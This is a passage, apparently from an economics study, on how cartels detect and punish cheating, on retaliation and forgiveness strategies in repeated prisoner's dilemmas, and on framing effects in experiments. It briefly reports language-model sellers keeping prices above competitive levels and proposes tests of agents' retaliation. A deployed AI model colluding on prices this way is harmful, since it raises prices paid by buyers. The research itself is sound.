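The cause of the price wars is less certain. Ellison (1994) found some support for Green and Porter's theory in the cartel's record. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, Ellison found that unexpected changes in demand set off the wars, with little evidence that suspicious market shares did. Their own analysis suggests that surprises in New York grain prices were the trigger. That broadly fits a theory in which wars start without cheating. But Green and Porter's wars start when demand is weak, and one of the surprises Mariuzzo and Walsh describe is a sudden rise in the grain price.

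Some of the price wars may not have been punishments. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed many cartel studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and concluded that price wars often come from bargaining problems as conditions change. The Chicago and Atlantic Railway entered the market in mid-1883, before the wars of 1884 and 1885, and a dispute over its share could have produced much the same price data as punishment would.

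### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Green and Porter's firms start and end their price wars together because they all watch the same price. Two tit-for-tat players have no such common signal, so one accidental defection starts the endless alternation described in the previous section. In the table below, B means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by accident. The last two columns show the same accident under a more tolerant rule, in which each player defects only after the other has defected twice in a row.

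| Round | Tit-for-tat: A, B | Points: A, B | Tolerant rule: A, B | Points: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperate, **defect** | 0, 5 | Cooperate, **defect** | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 4 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 5 | Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |
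| 6 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Total | | 13, 18 | | 15, 20 |

Without the mistake, the players would have earned 36 points together. Under tit-for-tat they earn 31, and they lose another point in every further round. The tolerant players earn 35 and lose nothing more. The tit-for-tat pair would have fallen into the same alternation if B had cooperated in round 2 and A had misread the move as a defection.

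If mistakes keep happening and are equally likely to turn either move into the other, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. Each then averages 2.25 points instead of 3. This is true however rare the mistakes are, because the effects of each mistake last longer when the next one takes longer to come.

But a partner can exploit the tolerant rule by defecting in every second round, which earns an average of 4 points per round and never provokes retaliation, much like Stigler's cheat who takes a few customers from each rival. Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random, so it is harder for a partner to know which defections will go unpunished.

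### How cartels watch their members

Price wars are costly for every cartel member, including those who kept their promises. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels prefer to invest in monitoring, for example by selling through a joint agency or reporting regularly to one another.

Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how the five main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, enforced a sales quota for each company in the early 1990s. Each company sent its sales figures to Kanji Mimoto, an employee of the producer Ajinomoto, who prepared a monthly scorecard. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less than theirs. The cartel could therefore punish one offender without starting a price war, which the firms in Green and Porter's model can't do because they don't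 know who has overproduced.

When firms report their own sales, a cheat can understate them. One lysine producer, Cheil, later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures, and Ajinomoto itself hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Citric acid producers, who ran a similar scheme, had independent Swiss auditors check their reports. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that honest reporting can still be an equilibrium if total demand isn't too volatile. In the simplest case, everyone knows total demand, so the reports won't add up to it if a firm understates its sales.

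Sometimes the authorities have supplied the information themselves. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that average prices for those grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. They found that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. They favoured the explanation that publication had weakened price competition, as Stigler's theory would predict when firms can no longer hide discounts.

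### What software changes

Software can check rivals' posted prices far more often than a person would. In the two-seller example from the first section, a seller who undercuts its rival earns an extra 2,000 a week. If the rival takes eight weeks to notice, the undercutter gains 16,000. The gain falls to less than 300 if the rival's program matches the cut within a day, and to about 12 if it does so within an hour. With such a fast response, even a short price war would cost the undercutter more than it gained from the cut.

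This works only for prices that the program can see, such as those on a rival's website, and not for a private discount or free delivery that a salesperson has promised to one customer. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two language-model sellers less information about its rival's past prices, the markup fell from 22 to 7 per cent. Speed can make errors worse, because two programs that copy each other's prices every minute could repeat a mistaken cut hundreds of times before anyone at either company noticed.

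### Testing an agent's ability to detect cheating

If an agent can't see its partner's moves clearly, its reciprocity score depends on both its willingness to retaliate and its ability to detect defections. A tit-for-tat player that misreads one move in five scores 0.6 instead of 1. In the example with six-week price wars, a seller that isn't in a price war will charge the high price next week with probability 0.975 if its rival complied and 0.75 if its rival cut its price. Its score is only 0.225, even though the two sellers keep 87 per cent of the gain from collusion.

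A test of detection would therefore have to vary the noise in what the agent sees. The researcher could show the agent the same fall in sales in two markets, one with steady demand and one with widely fluctuating demand, and record how often it retaliates in each. An agent that can weigh the evidence should retaliate more often in the steady market.

The test should also vary how long a defection stays hidden, revealing it after one round in some games and after five in others. An agent that looks only at the latest move may miss an old defection or mistake a rival's late punishment for a new defection.

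Finally, the researcher would have to hide some of the partner's actions. The partner could keep its posted price high while giving secret discounts, so that the agent sees only its own falling sales. The researcher could then let the agent pay for an audit of the partner's sales, to test whether the agent looks for better evidence before cutting its own price.

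## How hard to retaliate and when to forgive

A player who notices or suspects a defection must decide how harshly to retaliate and for how long. Harsher or longer retaliation makes defection less attractive, but it also does more harm when the defection was accidental or never happened.

In a prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players can make punishment harsher only by making it last longer, because a partner can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting. One round of mutual defection deters nobody who discounts the future at all. Two rounds deter anyone with a discount factor of at least 0.62, and three lower the threshold to 0.54. Punishing forever lowers it only to 0.50, so most of the deterrence comes from the first few rounds.

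### Five responses to one accident

Suppose two players follow the same strategy and one of them defects once by accident. The table shows what happens next and how many points the pair loses compared with unbroken cooperation, including 1 point in the round of the accident. The last column gives the long-run average a partner could earn by always defecting. A partner who always cooperates earns 3.

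| Strategy | After the accident | Points the pair loses | Average for a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Both defect for ever | 4 per round, for ever | 1 |
| Two-round trigger | Both defect for two rounds, then cooperate | 9 | 2.33 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting for ever | 1 per round, for ever | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 10% of defections | They take turns defecting, for nine more rounds on average | 10 on average | 1.4 |
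| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defect for one round, then cooperate | 5 | 3 |

The two-round trigger, one of the strategies that Kasberger and colleagues consider, punishes for two rounds regardless of what anyone does in the meantime, so it needs two rounds of memory. The 10 per cent version of generous tit-for-tat comes from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Payne and Alloui-Cros entered it in tournaments against language models.

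Win-stay, lose-shift recovers fastest but is also the easiest to exploit. Against a constant defector it cooperates every second round, so it averages 0.5 points a round while the defector averages 3. A seller who used it against a persistent discounter would keep raising its price and losing customers. A constant defector gains nothing against tit-for-tat, though a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating still averages 2.5.

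A strategy can also combine forgiveness with deterrence by counting the partner's defections. Payne and Alloui-Cros also included a strategy called Gradual, which answers each defection with as many defections as the partner has committed so far and then cooperates for two rounds. Punishment therefore lasts one round for a first offence and grows longer with each repeat.

### The limit on generosity

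Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability *g*. When both players use it, a higher *g* lets them recover sooner from an accident, which lowers their combined score by 1/*g* points on average. But if *g* is too high, a player can score more by defecting than by cooperating.

Suppose you defect once against such a player and then go back to cooperating. You gain 5 − 3 = 2 points now. Your partner retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − *g*, and when that happens you earn 0 instead of 3. With a discount factor of δ, the threat deters you if

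2 ≤ δ × (1 − *g*) × 3

If you planned to keep defecting instead, retaliation would cost you 5 − 1 = 4, which is easier to deter. In other games the second plan can be the more tempting one, so the general formula uses whichever loss is smaller:

largest *g* = 1 − (deviation payoff − cooperation payoff) ÷ (δ × smaller loss)

The smaller loss is either the cooperation payoff minus the payoff from being exploited or the deviation payoff minus the punishment payoff, whichever is less. In Axelrod's dilemma, the largest share of defections a player can forgive is therefore 1 − 2 ÷ (3δ). That is just under a third if the partner is almost perfectly patient, 26 per cent if δ is 0.9, and zero if δ is 2/3.

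In Payne and Alloui-Cros's main tournaments, each match had either a 10 or a 25 per cent chance of ending after every round. Ignoring their cap of 30 rounds, these chances correspond to discount factors of 0.9 and 0.75. At 0.75, the limit on forgiveness is 11 per cent, so their generous player was only just strict enough to deter defection. They also ran a tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, in which even strict tit-for-tat could not have deterred a defection.

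The limit on forgiveness also depends on the payoff from mutual cooperation. In Kasberger and colleagues' games, with a discount factor of 0.95, a player could forgive at most 5 per cent of defections when mutual cooperation earns 32, 58 per cent when it earns 40, and 92 per cent when it earns 48. An agent that forgives half of all defections could therefore be too lenient to deter defection in the first game but still deter it in the other two.

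### A short, harsh price war

Sellers can choose from many prices, so they can vary the severity of a punishment. In the 1980s the economist Dilip Abreu showed how doing so can support collusion that grim trigger can't. His "stick-and-carrot" punishment begins with a short price war, harsher than ordinary competition, after which everyone returns to high prices. If a seller refuses to take part, the price war starts again. Sellers are willing to endure the losses because that is the only way back to high prices.

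In Lee's four-seller market, for example, where each unit costs 1 to supply, a seller that undercuts the others can gain at most 0.154 on top of its monopoly-price profit of 0.201. Grim trigger deters this only if the discount factor is at least 0.56. A single round at the competitive price would cost the undercutter only 0.120, which is less than that gain, so a one-round punishment has to use a price below the competitive level.

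| Price in the one-round war | Each seller's profit in that round | Discount factor needed to deter the original cut | Discount factor needed to make sellers join the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | −0.050 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | −0.100 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | −0.150 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.20 | −0.200 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The scheme works only if the discount factor meets both requirements. The best war price is therefore about 0.40, which lowers the minimum discount factor to 0.44. At a discount factor of 0.5, this punishment would work but grim trigger would not. A war price of 0.20 would deter undercutting more, but the scheme would require more patience overall because sellers would be tempted not to take part in the war.

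The short price war also costs sellers less if it starts by mistake. With a discount factor of 0.95, one round at 0.40 costs each seller about 0.33 in present value, while a permanent return to competition costs about 2.3.

Four real companies seem unlikely to sell at 60 per cent below cost as a punishment, especially without discussing it first. Still, sellers would already need less patience with a price war at 0.60 than with grim trigger. When sellers can't observe each other perfectly, as in Green and Porter's model, the best punishment can also be harsher than a return to competition. Levenstein and Suslow credit this result to Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, whose optimal punishments vary randomly in length.

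### Agreeing to skip the punishment

Subgame perfection requires that no player would gain by abandoning a punishment alone, but both players might prefer to abandon it together. After a breach under grim trigger, each expects to earn 1 per round forever, though each could earn 3 if they agreed to resume cooperating. If they foresee that agreement, the threat no longer deters a breach. Game theorists call this the renegotiation problem. It also affects milder punishments, including Abreu's price war, since every seller would rather skip the war and return to collusion immediately.

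Cartel members who talk to one another are well placed to discuss dropping a punishment. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, describe how an organisation of Finnish wood-pulp producers promised to keep to a collusive agreement if the leading Spanish producer, ENCE, did the same, and threatened to punish ENCE if it didn't. The organisation could have used the same channel to offer to withdraw the threat.

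One solution is a punishment that benefits the injured party. Suppose that if you defect, you must then cooperate for one round while your partner defects, after which you both return to cooperation. Your partner earns 5 in that round instead of 3, so it has no reason to let you off. You would accept the punishment if δ is at least 1/3, since refusing would only postpone it. If δ is at least 2/3, the threat of this punishment deters you from defecting in the first place.

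This penance requires the same patience as tit-for-tat, but players would want to carry it out. After an accident, the pair loses only 2 points in total, less than under any strategy in the first table. However, the players have to remember who defected first. Tit-for-tat players can't, so they mistake each punishment for a new offence.

### Talk before retaliation at the Sugar Institute

American sugar refiners between the world wars left unusually good evidence of how a cartel handles breaches. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied detailed notes of the weekly meetings of the refiners' trade association, the Sugar Institute. The Institute made the refiners standardise their business practices so that price cuts were easier to see. Prices rose, although the Institute didn't fix prices or output.

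The refiners used the meetings to interpret and adapt their rules and to decide whether someone had cheated. A refiner could also explain an unusual action in advance so that the others wouldn't mistake it for cheating. Levenstein and Suslow recount that members kept finding new ways to cheat that the rules didn't cover, and the Institute responded with new restrictions.

Genesove and Mullin found that refiners cheated but faced only limited retaliation, partly because of their contracts with their selling agents. This is nearly the reverse of Green and Porter's model, in which nobody cheats and price wars break out anyway. The difference makes sense if firms lose less money by talking through uncertainty than by fighting price wars. The mild response could still have depended on the threat of a harsher one, and if that threat worked, the minutes would show little sign of it.

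### Compensation between cartel members

Some cartels replaced most of their retaliation with compensation for members below quota. The lysine and citric acid cartels did this through compulsory purchases from those members. After a meeting in November 1991, for example, the citric acid cartel determined that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country paid 4 dollars into a common fund for each ton above its quota and received 2 dollars for each ton below it.

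Harrington and Skrzypacz show why such payments can hold up prices. In their model, a firm pays an amount *z* to the others for every unit it sells, and they share it equally. If a rival makes the sale instead, the firm receives its share of the rival's payment. With *n* firms, winning a sale from a rival therefore costs

*z* + *z* ÷ (*n* − 1) = *z* × *n* ÷ (*n* − 1)

With five firms and a payment of 0.20 per unit, the cost is 0.25, and each firm sets its price as if its production costs had risen by that amount. The payments cancel out on average, so the firms keep the extra revenue. The payment also makes undercutting unprofitable, even in the round in which it happens.

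The threat of a price war is still necessary, because a firm could avoid paying by under-reporting its sales. In the model, the cartel is more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low, so each unit a firm hides raises the risk of losing future profits. In a simple version where every level of demand within a range is equally likely, four firms can sustain the scheme if the highest level is less than twice the lowest. Temporary price wars would work as well as a permanent collapse.

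Compensation also helps with the renegotiation problem, because the companies that lost sales receive the payment and would not want to waive it. But companies that can meet, count tons and send invoices can operate the scheme more easily than pricing programs that can only observe each other's prices.

### What ends cartels

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) found that cartels that had carried out punishments were significantly more likely to die a "natural death", which includes collapses from cheating or new competition and cases in which a member turned the cartel in. The study covered 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990, which lasted about eight years on average. Only 19 per cent had carried out punishments. A third had compensation schemes, and these were significantly less likely to die naturally.

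This doesn't show that punishment destroys cartels, because the threat of retaliation was present in almost all the cartels, and a threat that works rarely has to be carried out. The cartels that punished were therefore mostly those in which deterrence had already failed. According to Levenstein and Suslow, many of them had basic disagreements about prices or market shares.

When the pipe producer Løgstør refused terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB, prices in major markets fell by 20 per cent, but the producers kept meeting. The data record only whether a cartel ever punished anyone, not when, so a price war in a cartel's last months counts the same as one after which the cartel lasted for years.

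The authorities were, however, less likely to break up the cartels that used punishment, perhaps because price wars made the market look competitive.

Cheating was common, but it was the main cause of collapse in only six of the 81 cartels. Members often tolerated small violations or punished them lightly, which most models of collusion can't explain. In their earlier survey of cartel research, Levenstein and Suslow concluded that new entrants and bargaining problems were the most frequent causes of failure. Disciplining its own members could not have saved the vitamin B6 cartel, for instance, which gave up after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3 to 48 per cent in two years.

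The evidence on patience is mixed. Cartels in the 2010 study were more likely to break up if a member earned too little to cover its interest payments, as theory predicts for a company that can't wait for future profits. Market interest rates had no clear effect in that study. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a later study of more than 500 American cartels by Levenstein and Suslow, found that breakups were more likely when real interest rates were high.

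### Predictions for each component

Retaliation should reduce defection by partners who are patient enough to care about it and can learn how the agent responds. Each extra round of punishment should deter less than the one before. For an agent that reacts only to its partner's last move and always returns cooperation, the reciprocity score is 1 − *g*. In Axelrod's dilemma, such an agent needs a score of at least about 0.67 to deter a single defection, or 0.74 if the discount factor is 0.9.

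Forgiveness should matter mainly after a seller cuts its price by accident or mistakes a fall in sales for a rival's price cut. Forgiving sellers should then return to high prices sooner than unforgiving ones. If sellers see every price and nobody makes mistakes, both kinds could charge the same high price for years.

Where information is poor, too much retaliation should use up the profits of collusion, because false alarms will trigger it. Too much forgiveness should invite undercutting, especially from a partner that experiments. Therefore, the most successful colluder in a noisy market would probably score somewhat below 1 for reciprocity.

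A strategy can also score low even if it can enforce high prices in the right market, as both grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift can. Against a partner that moves at random, grim trigger soon defects for good and scores about 0 over a long game. Win-stay, lose-shift also scores 0, because its response depends on its own last move as much as on its partner's.

To predict collusion, researchers should therefore record what happens after a defection, including how long the agent punishes and what its partner must do to restore cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments suggest that language models differ in these respects, since Gemini models punished defectors while Claude 3 Haiku was quicker to forgive. Measuring how harshly an agent punishes would take a game with more than two moves, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma can't choose between a small price cut and a ruinous one.

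## How people play dilemma and pricing games, and what framing changes

Experiments with paid volunteers show how closely people follow the theory. Researchers usually create a discount factor by ending the game at random, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did in their tournaments. A 75 per cent chance of another round represents a discount factor of 0.75.

### Cooperation in repeated dilemmas

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made more than 157,000 choices. Participants typically played a series of games, changing partners after each, so the data also show what people learn from experience. The table gives the estimated share of people who would cooperate in the first round of a game equivalent to one with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

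| | Discount factor 0.105 | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game if the discount factor is at least a third. Beginners barely respond to the discount factor, but experienced players respond strongly. The first experiments, in the 1970s and 1980s, found little effect, probably because people played only one repeated game under each set of conditions.

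Across all the games, 53 per cent of people cooperated in the first round of their fifteenth game when an equilibrium could support cooperation, compared with 17 per cent when none could. This condition is therefore better at predicting where cooperation will fail than where it will succeed.

Part of the difference comes from how much a player loses by cooperating when the partner defects. Two of the games had the same discount factor, 0.875. With payoffs rescaled so that each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a lone defector got 3.67 and the victim 0.33 in the first game, compared with 4 and −6 in the second. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation with a discount factor of only 0.25 in the first game and 0.33 in the second. Yet by the seventh repetition, 86 per cent of people opened with cooperation in the first game and only about a third did in the second.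 By the measure from the section on incentives, cooperating is worth the risk if you think the chance that your partner will play grim trigger is at least 5 per cent in the first game, or 35 per cent in the second.

People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though they were now usually facing someone else. Two groups with identical payoffs could therefore develop quite different habits because of chance differences in their first few games.

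### The strategies people choose

Researchers can infer strategies from people's moves or ask people to submit a plan that covers every situation. The table shows results that Dal Bó and Fréchette report from experiments using the second method. The payoffs are the same as in the games discussed earlier, with rewards of 32 and 48. Suspicious tit-for-tat opens with defection and then copies the other player. Other strategies make up the rest of each row.

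| Reward for mutual cooperation | Discount factor | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 53% | 6% | 5% | 14% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 14% | 17% | 39% | 7% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 22% | 6% | 25% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 25% | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 12% | 35% | 30% | 0% |

Always-defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most play in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions that Dal Bó and Fréchette compare. Few people cooperate unconditionally, and win-stay, lose-shift is never common. Kasberger and colleagues found the same pattern in new experiments with people, but their learning algorithms often adopted win-stay, lose-shift.

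People don't seem to choose strategies by working out the thresholds. With a reward of 32 and a discount factor of 0.75, people chose grim trigger and tit-for-tat equally often, even though only grim trigger can deter defection there. The suspicious players follow the same rule as the two sellers in the first section, who scored 1 for reciprocity but never reached a high price together.

People are more patient with their partners when moves sometimes go wrong by accident. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), each move had a one-in-eight chance of turning into its opposite, and 74 per cent of people used tit-for-tat or a more complicated cooperative strategy, compared with 47 per cent when there were no errors. Many of the more complicated strategies punish only after two or three defections. In another experiment, players received only private and sometimes false reports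 of each other's moves, which is closer to the position of Stigler's sellers. They were just as slow to punish but less ready to forgive.

Most of this cooperation appears to be strategic. Reuben and Suetens (2012) let players choose one move to use if the round was the last and another to use if it wasn't. People defected more in the last round, when few returned a partner's cooperation. They therefore reciprocated mostly to keep their partner cooperating in later rounds, and a colluding seller would have the same reason to keep its price high.

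### Experimental markets

In a typical market experiment, volunteers act as sellers and a computer does the buying. *How Much Collusion?* (Engel, 2007) combined about 500 variants of such experiments from more than 100 papers, and *Tacit Collusion* (Engel, 2015) extended the collection to 657 variants from 140 publications. On a scale from 0 (perfect competition) to 100 (the largest possible joint profit for the sellers), the markets in the later study average about 50.

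That doesn't mean the sellers achieved half of what collusion could bring. In a 1963 experiment, for example, three sellers chose quantities. Their total output would have been 60 under perfect competition, 45 in the one-round equilibrium, and 30 at maximum joint profit. They produced 48.1, which scores 40 on Engel's scale but would score below zero on the collusion index, because they earned less than they would have in the one-round equilibrium.

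The same difficulty affects comparisons between markets with different numbers of sellers. Engel found average scores of 56 with two sellers, 44 with three and 30 with four. But if sellers choose quantities and demand falls in a straight line as price rises, the one-round equilibrium scores 67, 50 and 40. So much of the decline in such markets could occur even if sellers colluded equally well. In markets where sellers of identical goods choose prices, the equilibrium usually stays near zero however many sellers there are, so the problem doesn't arise.

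Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, compared quantity-setting markets directly with the one-round equilibrium. They found some collusion between two sellers, while three tended to produce the equilibrium quantity. Markets of four or five sellers were never collusive and often produced more than the equilibrium. Playing more rounds may not change this, since Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found that four sellers were still too many to collude after 1,200 rounds. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other studies in which smaller markets were more collusive, although the difference between two and three sellers wasn't significant in a sample of managers.

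In Engel's data, letting sellers exchange unrestricted messages raised the score by about 25 points, and letting them make unenforceable agreements raised it by 23. Face-to-face conversation had no clear effect, which is hard to explain and may reflect the particular experiments that used it.

*Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* compares quantity-setting markets of two, four and six sellers. Two sellers colluded more easily than larger groups when sellers could not exchange messages, but the number of sellers made no significant difference when they could. The larger groups therefore gained the most from talking. In price-setting markets, Fonseca and Normann found in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* that talking raised profits for every number of sellers, with the largest gain in medium-sized markets.

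Exchanging messages doesn't change how much a firm gains by cutting its price or how much a rival can hurt it in response. So if larger groups can collude once they talk, they must already have had enough power to punish price cuts. They probably lacked a shared plan, which is the first of the two steps that Green and colleagues distinguish.

Automatic retaliation has an even larger effect. Some experiments let sellers offer a price-matching guarantee, a promise to match any lower price. A rival then gains almost nothing from a cut, because the response is immediate and certain. Engel found that such guarantees raised the score from 48 to 96. Replacing some of the human sellers with computers that played the one-round equilibrium lowered the score by 33 points. The computers never offered high prices, so people willing to reciprocate them had little opportunity to do so.

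### The same payoffs with a different story

Dilemma experiments usually use neutral words such as "option A", while market experiments mention prices and sellers. To learn whether the wording affects behavior, researchers must change it while keeping the payoffs fixed. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes an early example in which people cooperated more in a dilemma called "international negotiations" than in the same dilemma called "economic bargaining".

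In the best-known study, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students play a dilemma several times, calling it the "Community Game" for some and the "Wall Street Game" for others. About two-thirds of the students cooperated in the first round under the first name and about one-third under the second, and the gap persisted in later rounds. People who knew the students also predicted who would cooperate. Their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, gave similar results.

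"Wall Street" may bring greed to mind more than an ordinary pricing decision would. In *What does "clean" really mean?*, Engel and Rand (2014) tested a price-setting description directly. They recruited 809 Americans online, and each played one round of a dilemma under one of four descriptions. One description was neutral, with no story, and the others presented the players as members of a team, people jointly protecting themselves against a loss, or competitors setting prices in a market.

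There were two sets of payoffs. In both, mutual cooperation paid 20 cents each and a lone cooperator got nothing. In the first, a lone defector earned 28 cents and mutual defection paid 8. In the second, a lone defector earned 36 cents and mutual defection paid 16, which made cooperation more expensive. The percentages below follow from the published regression.

| Description | Cooperated, cheap version | Cooperated, expensive version |
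|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74% | 54% |
| Team | 73% | 48% |
| Joint protection | 77% | 39% |
| Price setting | 57% | 39% |

Compared with a neutral description, the price-setting story lowered cooperation by 17 points in one version and 15 in the other. The team story made no significant difference, so Engel and Rand concluded that people who receive a neutral description imagine a cooperative situation by default. The price-setting effect remained when they excluded the nearly 40 per cent of participants who failed at least one question about the payoffs.

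Neutral dilemmas may therefore overstate how willing people are to start with a high price. They may be less informative about retaliation, because nobody can retaliate in a single round. Still, different opening moves could have lasting effects. If every seller then copied its rival's last price, only pairs who both opened high would keep both prices high. At the opening rates in the cheap version, that would be 55 per cent of pairs after the neutral description and 33 per cent after the price-setting one, even though every seller would have the same reciprocity score.

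Engel cites this experiment as a reason for leaving neutrally described dilemmas out of the collection of market studies. Some experiments have combined a market story with a repeated dilemma. Rojas (2012), for example, told players about sellers, demand and output, and 21 to 45 per cent cooperated when they could work out each other's moves. Those rates are modest, but we can't tell how much the story contributed because the experiment had no neutral version.

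### Does a label change preferences or beliefs?

A friendly label might make you want to cooperate more, whatever you expect from the other player. Or it might leave your preferences unchanged but make you expect more cooperation from them. The second explanation still works only if people prefer to return cooperation, because a player who cared only about money would defect in a single-round game whatever the other player was likely to do.

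To test whether labels change players' desire to cooperate or their beliefs about each other, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) removed the need to guess the other player's move. When both players chose at the same time, they cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when only one player controlled their own move, and also when the second player could see the first player's move before choosing. If the label had created a desire to cooperate, it should have kept working in these versions. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that labels change beliefs, which helps players coordinate.

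Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020), in *Framing effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Dictator Game*, found that describing the choice as giving or taking affected behaviour in the dilemma but not in the dictator game. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no move, so the divider doesn't have to predict what the other will do. This also suggests that framing affects behaviour by changing what players expect from each other.

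The evidence favours the explanation that simple labels like these change what people expect the other player to do. A richer story could also remind people of a norm, such as that competitors should compete, and they might follow it even when they know what the other player will do.

The answer affects how long a framing effect should last in a repeated game. People can correct wrong beliefs by watching their partners, and the effect of a previous partner's opening shows that they learn this way. But wrong beliefs can also be self-confirming. If two sellers each expect a price war and open with low prices, neither will see evidence that the other would have kept its price high.

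### What a market adds to the dilemma

Moving from two choices to many prices changes the game, even if the wording stays the same. One example is the small market in Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), where sixty computerised buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 4. Sellers have no costs, can charge any whole number from 0 to 5, and share the buyers equally if they tie for the lowest price. Werner uses a price of 1 as the competitive benchmark, and the monopoly price is 4.

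Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 each per round. If one cuts its price to 3 while the other stays at 4, the seller that cut earns 180 that round. If both then charge 1 in every later round, they earn 30 each per round. Grim trigger therefore deters the cut if the discount factor is at least (180 − 120) ÷ (180 − 30) = 0.4.

Now suppose a researcher simplifies the market by allowing only two prices.

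| Prices allowed | Both high | You alone cut | Both low | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 120 | 180 | 90 | 0.67 |
| 4 and 2 | 120 | 120 | 60 | No gain from cutting |
| 4 and 1 | 120 | 60 | 30 | Cutting loses money |
| All six | 120 | 180, at a price of 3 | 30, at a price of 1 | 0.40 |

Only the first of the two-price games is a prisoner's dilemma. It makes collusion look harder than it is in the full market, because the sellers can't punish a cut with a price below 3. In the other two games, sellers have no incentive to cut their price. A player's behaviour in a two-price game may therefore reveal little about the market the game is supposed to represent, even if the experimenter describes both in the same words.

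Extra choices also give players more to agree on. Sellers could settle at 2 or 3 instead of 4, but people don't always choose a middle option. In an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti added a medium effort level to a joint project that had offered only high and low. The theory of renegotiation favoured medium effort, yet people rarely chose it. However, those players could send each other proposals, which pricing rivals usually can't. When researchers added a costly option for punishing the partner in other dilemmas, cooperation rose but average earnings didn't, and the people who earned the most cooperated without using that option.

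A price war among three or more sellers also hurts those who kept their prices high, so it helps to know who cut prices. Camera and Casari (2009) studied groups of four whose members changed partners from round to round. By the last game, people cooperated more when they could see who had made each move than when they saw the moves without names. In a market, even sellers who know who undercut them may be unable to punish only that seller.

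Unlike dilemmas, pricing games also involve buyers, whom sellers can harm by cooperating with each other. In Engel's data, scores were 22 points lower when buyers were people rather than computers. Sellers may have been reluctant to take money from another participant, but human buyers can also refuse a bad offer in the hope of a better one, so the drop isn't clear evidence that sellers cared about them. The drop is also only weakly significant after allowing for similarities among results from the same publication.

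### Whether the same people do both

People are fairly consistent across a series of dilemma games. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, those who cooperated in the first round of their first game were 29 percentage points more likely to start later games by cooperating, after accounting for the payoffs and their experience with partners.

Cooperation is much harder to predict from people's traits outside the game. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperation and risk aversion, patience, altruism, gender or economic training in games where an equilibrium could support cooperation. A single study they review found that groups with higher intelligence test scores learned to cooperate more when the discount factor was high. People who gave more in a dictator game cooperated more in repeated dilemmas only when no equilibrium could support cooperation.

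Trusting behaviour in one game also doesn't carry over reliably to another. Davis and colleagues (2016) found no correlation between people's choices in a trust game and their cooperation in a repeated dilemma. This is some reason to doubt that someone who reciprocates in a dilemma would also hold a high price in a market, but the evidence is indirect, because a trust game differs from a market at least as much as a dilemma does.

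In the joint-project experiment, a person's first choice no longer predicted their later ones once the researchers accounted for whether players had agreed to cooperate. The lasting difference between people may therefore be how they behave when they don't know what a partner will do. If so, people who act alike in a two-player dilemma could act differently in a market with many sellers and many possible prices, because there is more to be unsure about.

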